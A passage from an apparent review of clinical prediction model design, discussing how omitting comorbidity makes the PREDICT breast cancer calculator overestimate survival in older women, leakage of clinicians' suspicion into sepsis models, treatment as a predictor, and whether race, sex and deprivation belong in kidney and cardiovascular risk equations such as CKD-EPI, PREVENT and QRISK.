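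Two of the Dutch clinicians whom Binuya and colleagues interviewed complained about these omissions, yet both used PREDICT. One considered it good for the average woman but not for someone with more comorbidity, and still used it to show patients how much they might gain from treatment. The other wanted the model to include gene-expression results. When patients were thinking of stopping hormone therapy because of side effects, this clinician supported them by using PREDICT to show that the therapy would add only two percentage points to their ten-year survival. PREDICT's website had over 20,000 visits in October 2016 alone, and Dutch guidelines recommend version 2.2. The missing predictors have evidently not prevented wide use, but this does not show that leaving them out is harmless.

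Wolbink, van Bodegom-Vos and colleagues (2026), in *PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer*, measured the effect on older patients. They compared predictions with actual survival in 11,041 Dutch women aged 70 or over who had surgery after a diagnosis between 2005 and 2009. On average, PREDICT gave these women an 81.6% chance of surviving five years, but only 74.4% did. For ten years, the figures were 60.3% and 48.2%. The C statistic was a moderate 0.75 at five years. The registry had comorbidity data for about half of the women:

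| Number of comorbidities | Women | Predicted five-year survival | Actual five-year survival | Overestimate at five years (points) | Overestimate at ten years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,596 | 83.7% | 82.8% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1,730 | 82.1% | 75.4% | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 1,261 | 81.0% | 72.3% | 8.7 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 620 | 80.3% | 66.3% | 14.0 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 204 | 78.5% | 56.4% | 22.1 | 24.9 |
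| 5 or more | 97 | 77.5% | 43.3% | 34.2 | 41.5 |

Between the top and bottom rows, predicted survival falls by six points and actual survival by almost 40, so the predictors in PREDICT provide little information about comorbidity. Comorbidity is also common at this age; 71% of the women with data had at least one other illness. The estimate for women with five or more is imprecise (95% confidence interval 24 to 44 points), but the error grows steadily down the table.

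A developer who looked only at the C statistic could easily miss a problem of this size. De Boer, Bastiaannet and colleagues (2021) predicted deaths from causes other than breast cancer in 7,511 Dutch patients aged 70 or over (*Prediction of Other-Cause Mortality in Older Patients with Breast Cancer Using Comorbidity*). Age alone gave a C statistic of 0.62. Adding the number of comorbidities raised it to 0.64, and adding the Charlson index, which gives some illnesses more weight than others, raised it to 0.65.

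Wolbink and colleagues attribute most of PREDICT's error to deaths from other causes, which a model without comorbidity cannot predict well. The lack of comorbidity is probably only part of the explanation. In the invented hospital, the errors cancel out because the model overestimates risk for healthier patients and underestimates it for sicker ones. In the Dutch data, predictions were about right for women without comorbidity and too optimistic for everyone else, so they were too optimistic on average. Version 2.0 also lacked comorbidity, but in an earlier study of older patients, deaths within five years exceeded its predictions by only 7%, compared with 39% for version 3.1.

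Vreven, Verheul and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival*, tested both versions on the same 101,282 Dutch patients aged up to 85. Version 3.1 overestimated ten-year survival by only 1.9 percentage points overall. But among women over 75 with the most common type of tumour at stage II, its estimate was 12.2 points too high, compared with 8.8 for version 2.2. Neither version includes comorbidity, so the extra error in version 3.1 must come from something else that changed between them.

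Recalibration alone would therefore not solve the problem. If the developers lowered every older woman's predicted five-year survival by seven points, the average prediction would be about right, but predictions would be six points too low for women with no comorbidities and still 27 points too high for women with five or more.

Such errors can affect treatment. Grootes and colleagues describe how a breast unit in Cambridge uses PREDICT. The unit usually recommends chemotherapy if it is predicted to prevent more than five breast cancer deaths per 100 women over ten years, and usually advises against it if the number is below three. Suppose that 20 of 100 women would die of breast cancer within ten years if nothing else killed them first, and that chemotherapy would prevent four of those deaths. If other illnesses kill half of those 20 women before the cancer would have, chemotherapy prevents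 only about two. The unit would then usually advise against chemotherapy, whereas a benefit of four would have left the choice open. Only 2% of the women in Wolbink and colleagues' study had chemotherapy, but about half had hormone therapy and half had radiotherapy, whose benefits also shrink when other illnesses shorten life.

### Gene-expression tests

Leaving out gene-expression results seems to do much less harm. In *Prognostication and treatment predictions for estrogen receptor positive early-stage breast cancer*, Engelhardt, Binuya and colleagues (2025) added the 70-gene signature, sold as MammaPrint, to PREDICT 2.3, estimating its weight from a trial with 5,920 patients. The signature is a strong predictor, since a high-risk result was associated with roughly double the rate of death from breast cancer.

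In 3,323 other patients, adding the signature raised the C statistic for five-year breast cancer death from 0.71 to 0.76, though the confidence intervals overlapped widely. It improved decisions only at a threshold of 10%, where the extended model correctly identified four more patients per 1,000 tested as not needing chemotherapy. One of Binuya and colleagues' interviewees thought that most Dutch hospitals could not afford the test.

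The signature might be more useful for predicting recurrence or deaths after five years, neither of which Engelhardt and colleagues tested. Their results give PREDICT's developers a good reason to leave it out when predicting five-year mortality, but omitting comorbidity matters much more for older women. Clinicians had complained about both omissions, so their complaints could not have shown which was worse.

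### Reasons for leaving a predictor out

Grootes and colleagues say they omitted comorbidity because it was not recorded. This explains why they could not estimate a weight for it, but not whether the model is safe without one. The developers of the Age Gap Decision Tool, a calculator for women aged 70 or over with breast cancer, faced the same problem with one predictor. UK cancer registries do not record how much help patients need with daily activities, so the developers took its effect from a survey in the United States. This is better than ignoring the predictor if the effect is similar in both countries, but UK data would have to confirm that.

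Too many missing values can justify leaving out a predictor, but developers do not apply this reason consistently. Grootes and colleagues started with 372,110 patients, 42% of whom had no recorded oestrogen receptor status. They kept the predictor and excluded patients with incomplete data, because PREDICT needs separate formulas for receptor-positive and receptor-negative cancer. A value that is often missing from old records may be easy to obtain in the clinic today, so developers who drop a predictor because of missing values should say how often it is missing now.

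Unreliable or subjective measurement weakens a predictor, as with the ASA class in the VOCAL-Penn score. But a simpler version of the predictor may be reliable enough. De Boer and colleagues recommend counting comorbidities because a count predicted about as well as the Charlson index and takes doctors less time. A count still requires a rule about which illnesses to include, and theirs included any that required medication or seemed likely to shorten life.

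The cost of a test justifies leaving it out of a model if including its result would change few decisions. Whether the cost justifies this may differ between hospitals, because a hospital that already runs the test for every patient pays nothing extra to enter the result.

Developers have to leave out any value that becomes known only after the prediction. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, give discharge codes, later notes and pending test results as examples. Including such information makes a model look accurate in old records, but staff would not have it when they needed the prediction.

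Changes in care can make a predictor available too late to use. PREDICT uses the number of lymph nodes with cancer, which doctors learn from surgery. Vreven and colleagues note that the share of Dutch patients who had drug treatment before surgery rose from 9% in 2005 to 51% in 2023. PREDICT does not cover these patients, and Vreven and colleagues suggest that a model for them may need different predictors.

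### When the record reveals a doctor's suspicion

Some predictors are available when the model makes its prediction but reflect what the doctor already thinks. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test, the order appears in the record at once, and a model can use it to predict sepsis before the result comes back. Yang and colleagues argue that such a model can seem accurate by repeating clinicians' judgement. Software that minimises prediction error does not distinguish between signs of illness and signs that somebody has noticed the illness. The usual checks for information from the future will not detect this problem, because the order came before the prediction.

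Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations whose models used only administrative data and records of what staff did, without vital signs, laboratory results or notes. These models still came close to the accuracy of published models that used the full record. Such a model might be least useful where clinicians most need it, such as on a ward where staff are too busy to notice that a patient is deteriorating and so order no tests.

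The two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model suggest that the problem varies from model to model. Kamran and colleagues found that the first version did no better than guessing before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. For the second version, the range of C statistics across four health systems was only 0.02 lower when Wong and colleagues excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures.

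To test whether a model can predict a condition before doctors suspect it, Yang and colleagues recommend choosing a sign of suspicion in advance, such as the first relevant test order, and counting only predictions made before it. Researchers should then repeat the analysis with other signs, because some orders are routine and a doctor may suspect sepsis for hours before ordering a test. Removing test orders from the predictors does not remove every sign of suspicion, because a worried nurse may also measure blood pressure more often.

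The predictions that remain after this cut-off is applied cover different patients and earlier stages of illness, which may be harder to predict anyway. A fall in accuracy is therefore not an exact measure of how much the model relied on clinicians.

A developer who claims that a model recognises deterioration before the staff do needs stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues propose that independent reviewers read each patient's record as it stood at successive times, without seeing later events or the model's output. For example, they might use the record as it stood at 6 a.m. on the third day after pancreatic surgery to judge whether the patient's recovery was off course. Researchers would then compare when the reviewers could first recognise the problem, when the model raised an alert and when staff first acted. The model would have to run silently, with its alerts hidden from staff. Yang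 and colleagues do not apply this method to a model.

A clinician's suspicion is still a legitimate predictor if the model is meant for use after the suspicion arises. For instance, the Wells score for blood clots in the lung depends partly on it. A doctor who uses the score has already thought of a clot and wants to know whether to investigate further. An early warning model that relied on suspicion would mostly alert doctors to patients they are already worried about.

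### Treatment as a predictor

Treatment is a special case because doctors may use the prediction to decide whether to treat. Suppose patients have a 20% risk of an event without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat 60% of them. A model that ignores treatment predicts 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14% for everyone. A hospital could use this figure to plan beds, provided its doctors continue to treat 60% of patients. But a doctor deciding whether to treat someone needs to know the risk with treatment (10%) and without it (20%).

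Adding treatment as an ordinary predictor does not necessarily solve this, because doctors choose whom to treat. If they avoid treating frail patients, the treatment will look more effective than it is. In Wolbink and colleagues' study, PREDICT overestimated five-year survival by 3.1 percentage points for women who had radiotherapy and by 11.2 for those who did not. PREDICT already accounts for the benefit of radiotherapy, so a likely explanation is that women who went without it were frailer in ways the model does not capture.

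For PREDICT, Grootes and colleagues took treatment effects from pooled randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, rather than estimating them from the registry. These effects correspond to a reduction in the rate of breast cancer death of 32% for hormone therapy, 22% for chemotherapy and 16% for radiotherapy. PREDICT can therefore show a patient's expected survival with and without each treatment.

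The underlying death rate also has to be right. According to Wolbink and colleagues, the rate in version 3.0 was an average that included the benefits of the treatments patients had received. Version 3.1 corrected for this, which raised the predicted risk of dying from breast cancer and the predicted benefit of treatment. Even so, Vreven and colleagues found that version 3.1 overestimated ten-year survival by 6.7 percentage points in patients who had no additional treatment after surgery, though these patients may have differed from the others in ways that affected their survival. Doctors rely on the predicted survival without additional treatment when they decide whether to add it.

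Treatment is easier to include as a predictor if doctors have already chosen it. In *Improved risk estimation of locoregional recurrence, secondary contralateral tumors and distant metastases*, Völkel, Hueting and colleagues (2021) developed INFLUENCE 2.0 to help plan check-ups after breast cancer treatment. They combined HER2 status and antibody treatment into a single predictor because doctors give the antibodies only for HER2-positive tumours. Compared with HER2-negative patients, the rate of distant metastasis was 30% lower in HER2-positive patients who had the antibodies and 19% higher in those who did not. These figures can help predict a patient's outcome after treatment, but they do not measure how well the antibodies work, because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

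### Extend the model, warn users or adjust by hand?

If an omission causes serious errors in an identifiable group, extending the model is the most reliable remedy, provided that developers can get the data. The Age Gap Decision Tool, for example, includes comorbidity through the Charlson index. Another calculator for older patients, PORTRET, had a C statistic of 0.76 for five-year mortality, almost the same as PREDICT's 0.75, but was much better calibrated. Actual deaths were 4% below PORTRET's predictions and 39% above PREDICT's. Some of the researchers worked on both PORTRET and the new evaluation of PREDICT, and PORTRET may have had an advantage because its developers used Dutch data. But only 11 of the 137 model users in Binuya and colleagues' survey were familiar with PORTRET, compared with 127 for PREDICT.

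Each new predictor also makes a model harder to test. PREDICT has included smoking since version 3.0, but none of the databases in *External validation of PREDICT Breast v3.1 for overall survival in international cohorts* recorded it. Wolbink and colleagues had to assume that none of the women smoked. When they assumed instead that all of them did, PREDICT's average overestimate of ten-year survival fell from 12.1 to 7.9 points. PREDICT overestimated survival under both assumptions, and the true error must lie between these two figures, but the missing data make its size less certain.

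Developers can make a new predictor optional. PREDICT works without Ki-67, progesterone receptor status or how the cancer was found, so a hospital that does not measure Ki-67 can still use it. Comorbidity could be optional too, although a patient whose doctor left it blank would still get a prediction that does not account for it, as now.

Warning doctors about a missing predictor takes less time and money than adding it to the model, but the warning has to be specific. A doctor who reads only that PREDICT "does not include comorbidity" cannot tell whether a patient's predicted survival is two percentage points too high or 40. The interviewee who complained about comorbidity already knew it was missing, so the size of the error for patients with one, two or three other illnesses would have been more useful.

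The remaining option is for clinicians to adjust the prediction themselves, but there is little evidence on whether this improves accuracy. Wolbink et al. and Vreven et al. tested PREDICT's own predictions, not predictions that doctors had adjusted for comorbidity.

The closest evidence concerns Adjuvant! Online, a calculator that is no longer available. Doctors could choose a comorbidity grade, such as "minor problems" or "average for age", but the calculator did not define the grades. De Boer and colleagues report that its predictions were inaccurate for patients over 65, particularly those with several comorbidities, and mention the undefined grades as a possible reason. Asking doctors to grade comorbidity therefore does not guarantee accurate predictions, but the calculator's formula may also have been at fault, so this does not show that doctors' judgement made the predictions worse.

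Adjusting a prediction by hand is difficult even for a doctor who knows how strong the missing predictor is. In the invented hospital, severe comorbidity triples the risk. A doctor using the model based on age might triple the 11% it predicts for a younger patient with severe comorbidity and get 33%, close to the true 30%. Doing the same for a patient over 80 would make a fairly good prediction much worse, turning 26% into 78%, because the model's figure for that age group already includes most of the effect of comorbidity.

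To test whether doctors improve a model's predictions by adjusting them, researchers could record both the original and revised predictions and compare each with the patient's outcome. Until they do, clinicians have better grounds for adjusting a prediction if a validation study has measured the model's error in patients like theirs, because adjusting by instinct may replace one error with another.

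### What a written justification should contain

The developers of the Age Gap Decision Tool explain on its website why it does not include certain predictors, so clinicians can find the reasons without reading a scientific paper. The tool leaves out performance status, a grade of how active a patient is, because cancer registries do not routinely collect it. It does not ask for ethnicity, partly for reasons of fairness. But the explanation for performance status does not indicate how wrong the predictions may be for a patient who spends most of the day in bed.

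An adequate justification would cover:

- The reason for the omission, with evidence. For example, developers could report what percentage of values were missing, how often doctors disagreed on the measurement or what the test costs.
- The patients it affects, and whether their predicted risk is likely to be too high or too low.
- The size of the error in these patients, in data that include the predictor. If nobody has measured it, the developers should say so.
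- The effect on decisions, at the thresholds that doctors actually use.
- Advice for these patients, such as a different model or a measured correction.

Developers should put the most important points next to the prediction, where doctors will see them. For PREDICT 3.1, the note on comorbidity could read:

> This calculator does not account for other illnesses, because the cancer registry behind it does not record them. In a Dutch study of women aged 70 or over, predicted five-year survival was about right for women with no other illness, but 7 percentage points too high for women with one and 14 percentage points too high for women with three. The calculator may therefore overstate how much women with other illnesses would gain from treatment. A calculator that includes these illnesses may suit them better.

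## Should race, sex and social circumstances be predictors?

Race, ethnicity, sex and poverty can all improve predictions, but developers disagree about whether models should use them. The developers of the Age Gap Decision Tool, for example, left out ethnicity partly for fairness, a different kind of reason from missing data or the cost of a test.

Suppose two ethnic groups, A and B, are the same size. In both groups, people living in poverty have a 20% risk of a heart attack and everyone else has a 10% risk. Half of group A lives in poverty, compared with a tenth of group B, so the average risk is 15% in group A and 11% in group B. A hospital treats anyone whose predicted risk is above 12%.

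| Predictor in the model | Predicted risk in group A | Predicted risk in group B | Whom the hospital treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13% | Everyone |
| Ethnicity | 15% | 11% | All of group A, nobody in group B |
| Poverty | 20% if poor, 10% if not | 20% if poor, 10% if not | Poor people in both groups |

If the developers have no data on poverty, ethnicity improves their predictions because it is correlated with poverty. The model is then well calibrated in both groups, but the hospital treats people in group A who don't need treatment and misses the poor people in group B. Doctors might also conclude that group A is biologically prone to heart attacks, which is false in this example.

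Ethnicity can also reflect unequal care in the past. If doctors investigated one group less thoroughly, its records contain fewer diagnoses. A model built on those records will predict too low a risk for that group, which gives doctors a reason to keep investigating it less.

### The kidney equation

The best-known dispute is about a formula that estimates a patient's current kidney function rather than a future risk. It estimates the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the millilitres of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring GFR directly is laborious, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a muscle waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. According to *Kidney function estimation equations*, a narrative review, the CKD-EPI research consortium developed its 2009 equation on data from 8,254 people and validated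 it on 3,896.

That equation used creatinine, age, sex and race. Black participants in the development data had a higher measured GFR than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. The equation therefore multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159, as *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* explains.

In the United States, patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant when their GFR is 20 or lower. The equation multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159. If the unadjusted estimate was 18, a white patient qualified, but a Black patient with the same test result, age and sex did not, because the adjusted estimate was 20.9. The Black patient qualified only when the unadjusted estimate fell to 17.3 (20 / 1.159). If that estimate was falling by 3 a year, the Black patient would have qualified about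 11 months after the white patient.

In 2020, two American kidney organisations set up a task force of 97 experts and patients to reconsider the equation. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that some people saw the removal of race as an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought the equation itself lacked scientific merit because it reduced race to a yes-or-no question and ignored social circumstances and genetic ancestry. The task force recommended removing race in 2021, and the national transplant network required hospitals to use a new equation from 27 July 2022. The network later had hospitals credit Black patients already on the list with the waiting time they had lost under the old equation.

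The CKD-EPI consortium refitted the equation without race instead of just deleting the multiplier, which also changed the estimates for everyone else. In the developers' own validation data, the 2009 equation had overestimated GFR by a median of 3.7 in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The 2021 equation underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. The typical error for Black patients is about as large as before but in the opposite direction, and the gap between the two groups' errors has more than doubled, from 3.2 to 7.5.

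Whether this is an improvement depends on the decision. A low estimate gets a patient onto the transplant list sooner, but it may also lead a doctor to reduce a drug's dose or withhold the drug.

The measured effects on diagnosis and treatment have mostly been small. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* (2026) compared the old and new equations in 21,617 people in Amsterdam. The new equation gave lower estimates of kidney function for people of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin and slightly higher ones for the others. Somewhat more people of African ancestry met the definition of chronic kidney disease, but the old and new classifications agreed almost perfectly, and predictions of cardiovascular risk hardly changed. The participants were adults under 71 from the general population, few of whom would have been close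 to needing a transplant, so the study provides little evidence about the patients for whom the change matters most. The study of the 1.159 multiplier found a minimal effect on drug dosing and eligibility in 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones.

### Two answers for heart disease

American and British researchers have made opposite choices about race in models of cardiovascular risk. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, published in 2023, estimate the 10-year and 30-year risk of heart attack, stroke and heart failure. They replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations of 2013, which had separate formulas for Black and white adults and no formula for anyone else.

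In *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease*, Khan, Coresh and colleagues (2023) explain that PREVENT's developers decided before building the model to leave out race. They regard race as a social category that stands for people's differing experiences, including racism. Using it as a predictor could suggest that it is a biological cause, that differences between groups cannot be changed, or that patients of different races need different treatment. Instead, the developers offered an index of social deprivation, based on the patient's zip code, as an optional predictor.

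The American Heart Association's *PREVENT Equations Frequently Asked Questions* also says that separate equations are unnecessary because predicted risk closely matches observed risk in all racial and ethnic groups. This argument depends on evidence, unlike the first, which would hold even if leaving out race made the predictions worse. Two large Californian studies have since tested this claim.

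Yan, Bacong and colleagues (*Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations*, 2025) studied 361,778 primary care patients in the north of the state. Au, Zhang and colleagues (*PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, 2026) studied 542,848 adults in the south. The table shows calibration for all cardiovascular events combined. The column for Yan and colleagues gives the slope of observed against predicted risk, and the other two give the ratio of observed to expected events. In every column, a figure above 1 means that PREVENT underestimated risk.

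| Group | Basic equation, north (slope) | Basic equation, south (ratio) | Full equation, south (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.59 |
| Black | 1.16 | not studied | not studied |
| Hispanic | 1.02 | not studied | not studied |
| Pacific Islander | not reported separately | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Asian, all | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Chinese | 0.73 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| Filipino | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
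| South Asian (Indian only in the north) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.19 |

PREVENT underestimated risk to about the same degree in Black and white patients, so there is no sign in these data that leaving out race disadvantages Black patients in particular. Its C statistic was also similar, at 0.77 for Black patients and 0.79 for white patients. But only 3% of the northern patients were Black. Nearly all patients in both studies also had health insurance, and PREVENT might do worse among people with less access to care.

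The full equation includes the deprivation index and two laboratory tests. In the south it gave lower predictions than the basic equation in every group, which improved the average prediction for Asian patients but made the underestimate for white patients much worse. This does not show that deprivation is a poor predictor, because Au and colleagues could not separate the effect of the index from that of the tests and the missing results. Over 70% of both the white and the Asian patients had no result for either test.

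The 2026 American cholesterol guideline adopted PREVENT and lowered the treatment thresholds. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, doctors should recommend drug treatment at a 10-year risk of 5% or more. Between 3% and 5%, they should discuss it with the patient and consider "risk enhancers" that PREVENT leaves out. The American College of Cardiology's *ACC/AHA Issue Updated Guideline for Managing Lipids, Cholesterol* (2026) lists South Asian and Filipino ancestry among these enhancers. Ancestry can therefore still affect treatment, but the doctor has to judge how much weight to give it.

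PREVENT's developers warned that the equations might underestimate risk in South Asian patients, who have high rates of diabetes and heart disease. The basic equation did not underestimate their risk in either Californian study. In both studies, it overestimated Filipino patients' risk when predicting only heart attack and stroke, the outcome the guideline uses. Filipino patients in the southern study had the highest rate of cardiovascular disease of any Asian group, but they also had the most diabetes and high blood pressure, which PREVENT already takes into account. On this evidence, a doctor who raised a Filipino patient's predicted risk because of ancestry would usually have made the prediction less accurate.

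British doctors use the QRISK models, which include ethnicity and the Townsend score, a measure of deprivation based on the patient's postcode. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues, 2024) describes the models' purpose as helping clinicians identify people at high risk. If that is the aim, the models should include ethnicity when it helps clinicians identify those people.

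*Cardiovascular risk assessment in South and Middle-East Asians* notes that older scores, such as the American Framingham score, were based on data without high-risk South Asians and may underestimate their risk. Some earlier British guidelines told doctors to multiply a South Asian man's Framingham risk by 1.4. One British study found that this worked reasonably well for men, but that the score underestimated risk in South Asian women, for whom the guidelines had no multiplier. A model that includes ethnicity as a predictor can estimate such adjustments from data.

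But including ethnicity does not guarantee good calibration in every group. In *Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease*, Tillin, Hughes and colleagues (2013) tested an earlier version, QRISK2, on 3,821 white, South Asian and African Caribbean Londoners and found that it still underestimated risk in South Asian women.

The results from California and London cannot show whether it is better to include race or leave it out, because the two families of models also differ in their other predictors, outcomes and populations. Answering that question requires comparing models that differ only in whether they use race.

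### The same model with and without race

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) compared models with and without race in 4,230 Californians who had had surgery for bowel cancer. Doctors could use such a model to decide who needs frequent check-ups. The model without race had an ideal calibration slope of 1.00 overall, but its slope in Black patients was 1.51, which means it underestimated the risk of those at high risk and overestimated the risk of those at low risk. Adding race, and letting its effect vary with the stage of the cancer, brought the slope for Black patients to 1.09.

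The researchers then assumed that doctors would offer intensive check-ups to anyone with a predicted three-year risk of at least 5%. They expressed net benefit as a percentage of its maximum possible value.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Recurrences missed, model without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
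| Recurrences missed, model with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False-positive rate, model without race | 69% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| False-positive rate, model with race | 64% | 75% | 76% | 82% |
| Net benefit, model without race | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Net benefit, model with race | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| Net benefit of intensive check-ups for everyone | 50.5% | 70.5% | 67.5% | 62.3% |

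Adding race did not reduce the total number of missed recurrences, which was about 34 with either model when calculated from the percentages and group sizes. The model with race missed about ten more recurrences in white patients and about nine fewer in all other patients. The overall C statistic was 0.75 for both models, so it did not reflect this shift.

Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may harm minority patients. Their calibration results support this, but their net benefit results support it less clearly. Net benefit was slightly lower for Black patients when the model included race, because the extra false alarms outweighed the roughly one additional recurrence it caught. For Hispanic patients, giving everyone intensive check-ups was better than using either model. The differences are all small, and there were only about 60 recurrences among Asian patients and 75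 among Black patients.

Removing race did clearer harm in lung cancer screening. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* examined a model that estimates the years of life a person would gain from screening. Without race and ethnicity, its predictions became miscalibrated and far fewer African Americans qualified for screening. Those who lost eligibility would have been people likely to benefit, according to the more accurate model.

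Adding race to a model can make it miss more Black and Hispanic patients. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026) compared two models that predict which emergency patients will be admitted, one with race as a predictor and one without. Both were correct for 76.75% of patients, but the model with race identified 43% of the Black patients who were admitted, compared with 54% without race, and 39% of the Hispanic patients who were admitted, compared with 49%.

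These studies may differ partly because their models predict different kinds of outcome. Cancer recurrence is a biological event, although doctors still have to find it, while admission is a doctor's decision. If doctors admitted Black patients less often than equally ill white patients, a model that includes race can predict admissions more accurately and still be a poor guide to who needs a bed. Developers cannot tell from the records whether a lower admission rate reflected less need or unequal care. They therefore have a stronger case for using race when the outcome does not depend on how doctors treated each group.

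In some models race adds almost nothing, so developers have little reason to defend including it. In *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race*, a study of bowel growths that are cancerous or may become so, variable selection left race out of the model. When the researchers added it, African Americans' odds of having these growths were 1.08 times those of European Americans, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.54.

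### Are there better predictors than race?

Opponents of using race as a predictor object that the categories are too crude, and the Californian results support this objection. PREVENT overestimated risk in Asian patients as a whole, but in northern California its predictions were almost exactly right for Indian patients and much too high for Chinese patients. A single adjustment for "Asian" would have corrected the average but made predictions for Indian patients worse. Categories also change meaning between countries. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* points out that the Black participants in the CKD-EPI research were African Americans, whereas a European consortium recruited Black participants in France, Ivory Coast and Congo. Some countries also do not record race consistently. It was the item most often missing when Hueting and colleagues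 tried to validate breast cancer models in the Dutch registry.

Those who support using race as a predictor can reply that crude categories should be refined rather than dropped, but finer categories need more data. When Khor and colleagues built a separate model for each group, the C statistic for Asian and Pacific Islander patients fell from 0.72 to 0.68, probably because there were only 490 of these patients. Splitting them further into Chinese, Filipino and Indian patients would have left too few in each group for reliable estimates.

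The other main objection is that using race entrenches inequality by making worse outcomes in one group look natural. Khor and colleagues answer that leaving race out can also hide inequality. They cite research in which the kidney equation without race made the gap in kidney failure and death between Black and white patients look smaller than it was. Researchers can avoid both problems to some extent by recording race and reporting a model's accuracy in each group, whether or not the model uses race. Such records made it possible to discover how PREVENT performs in Filipino patients.

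Developers can also separate the prediction from the rule for acting on it. The lung screening study kept race in the model but tried a "counterfactual" rule for deciding who qualified for screening. More African Americans became eligible and nobody lost eligibility. The additional scans cost money, but hospitals can debate that expense openly without making the predictions less accurate.

The most attractive option is to measure the factors that race stands in for, as in the last row of the invented example. Khan, Coresh and colleagues describe a study in which differences in neighbourhood, income, behaviour and psychological factors explained nearly all of the excess risk of diabetes in Black Americans. If a diabetes model included these factors, adding race should improve it little. Few large datasets contain them, which is why PREVENT's only social predictor is the deprivation index.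 *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* (2026) reports that PREVENT's developers could estimate the effect of the index only in a smaller group of participants.

Like the Townsend score, the index describes an area, so a doctor and a cleaner in the same zip code get the same value. Au and colleagues cite research in which adding individual social circumstances to PREVENT and the index improved calibration in both Black and white participants. But someone would have to ask patients about their income, education and housing, and lack of time was already the main barrier for the British family doctors in Brown and colleagues' survey. Some patients may also prefer not to answer.

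People can object to deprivation as a predictor for the same reasons as race. If poor patients see doctors less often, their records will contain fewer diagnoses, and a model may underestimate their risk. But a doctor who learns that a patient cannot afford medicine or healthy food may be able to help, whereas knowing the patient's race does not directly suggest anything the doctor could do.

For kidney function, a better laboratory test may make the dispute less important. The kidneys also remove cystatin C from the blood, and its level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. Researchers have developed equations without race that use cystatin C alone or with creatinine. Using them costs more because the laboratory has to run a second test, but that may be worthwhile for a patient close to a threshold for a transplant or a dangerous drug.

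### Sex

Sex is much less controversial than race as a predictor. PREVENT excludes race but has separate equations for women and men, and the 2021 kidney equation also kept sex. The biological grounds for including sex are often stronger. Men have more muscle on average and therefore produce more creatinine, so the same blood creatinine level indicates different kidney function in a man and a woman. Sex is only a rough guide to muscle, however, and the estimate will be less accurate for a frail man or a female weightlifter.

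Some predictors apply to only one sex. QR4, the newest QRISK model, uses pre-eclampsia and postnatal depression as predictors for women, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *New risk score for cardiovascular disease with improved performance*. The American cholesterol guideline treats pre-eclampsia and early menopause as risk enhancers. A doctor can ask about both when taking a woman's medical history, and neither is a proxy for something unmeasured.

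Developers can include sex as a single predictor or fit a separate equation for each sex. A single predictor shifts the log-odds by the same amount for everyone of the same sex. Separate equations also let the weights of other predictors differ, so diabetes could have a weight of 0.7 in men and 1.0 in women. Northwestern University's *New AHA equations predict heart disease risk younger and without using race* (2023) says PREVENT has separate equations because research in women has found differences in how heart disease presents and in the role of risk factors.

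Fitting separate equations splits the data, which can cause overfitting in a small study, as it did when Khor and colleagues fitted a model to each ethnic group. Overfitting was not a concern for PREVENT, with 6.6 million people, or for QR4, which Hippisley-Cox and colleagues developed on data from nearly 10 million adults.

Women and men may receive unequal care even where they differ biologically. If doctors fail to recognise some heart attacks in women because the symptoms differ from those they expect, an equation for women based on their records will predict too low a risk. As with overlooked cases of sepsis, testing the equation on similar records would not reveal the error. To find it, researchers would need to check every participant in a study for heart damage, including women whose doctors had suspected nothing.

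## What do published guidance and regulation require?

Some guidance explains how to build and test a model, such as the advice from Royston, Efthimiou and their colleagues on selecting predictors. Reporting guidelines list what authors should include in their article, and appraisal tools give readers questions for judging the finished study. None of these is law, so a journal can reject an article that ignores them, but a hospital can still use the model. Laws on medical devices and health software bind companies whether or not they publish anything.

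A study can satisfy one kind of guidance and fail another. If developers screen 50 candidate predictors in 60 patients and describe exactly how they did it, their article follows reporting guidance. But the screening itself goes against guidance on conduct, and readers who assessed the model with an appraisal tool would have reason to distrust it.

### TRIPOD+AI: what authors should report

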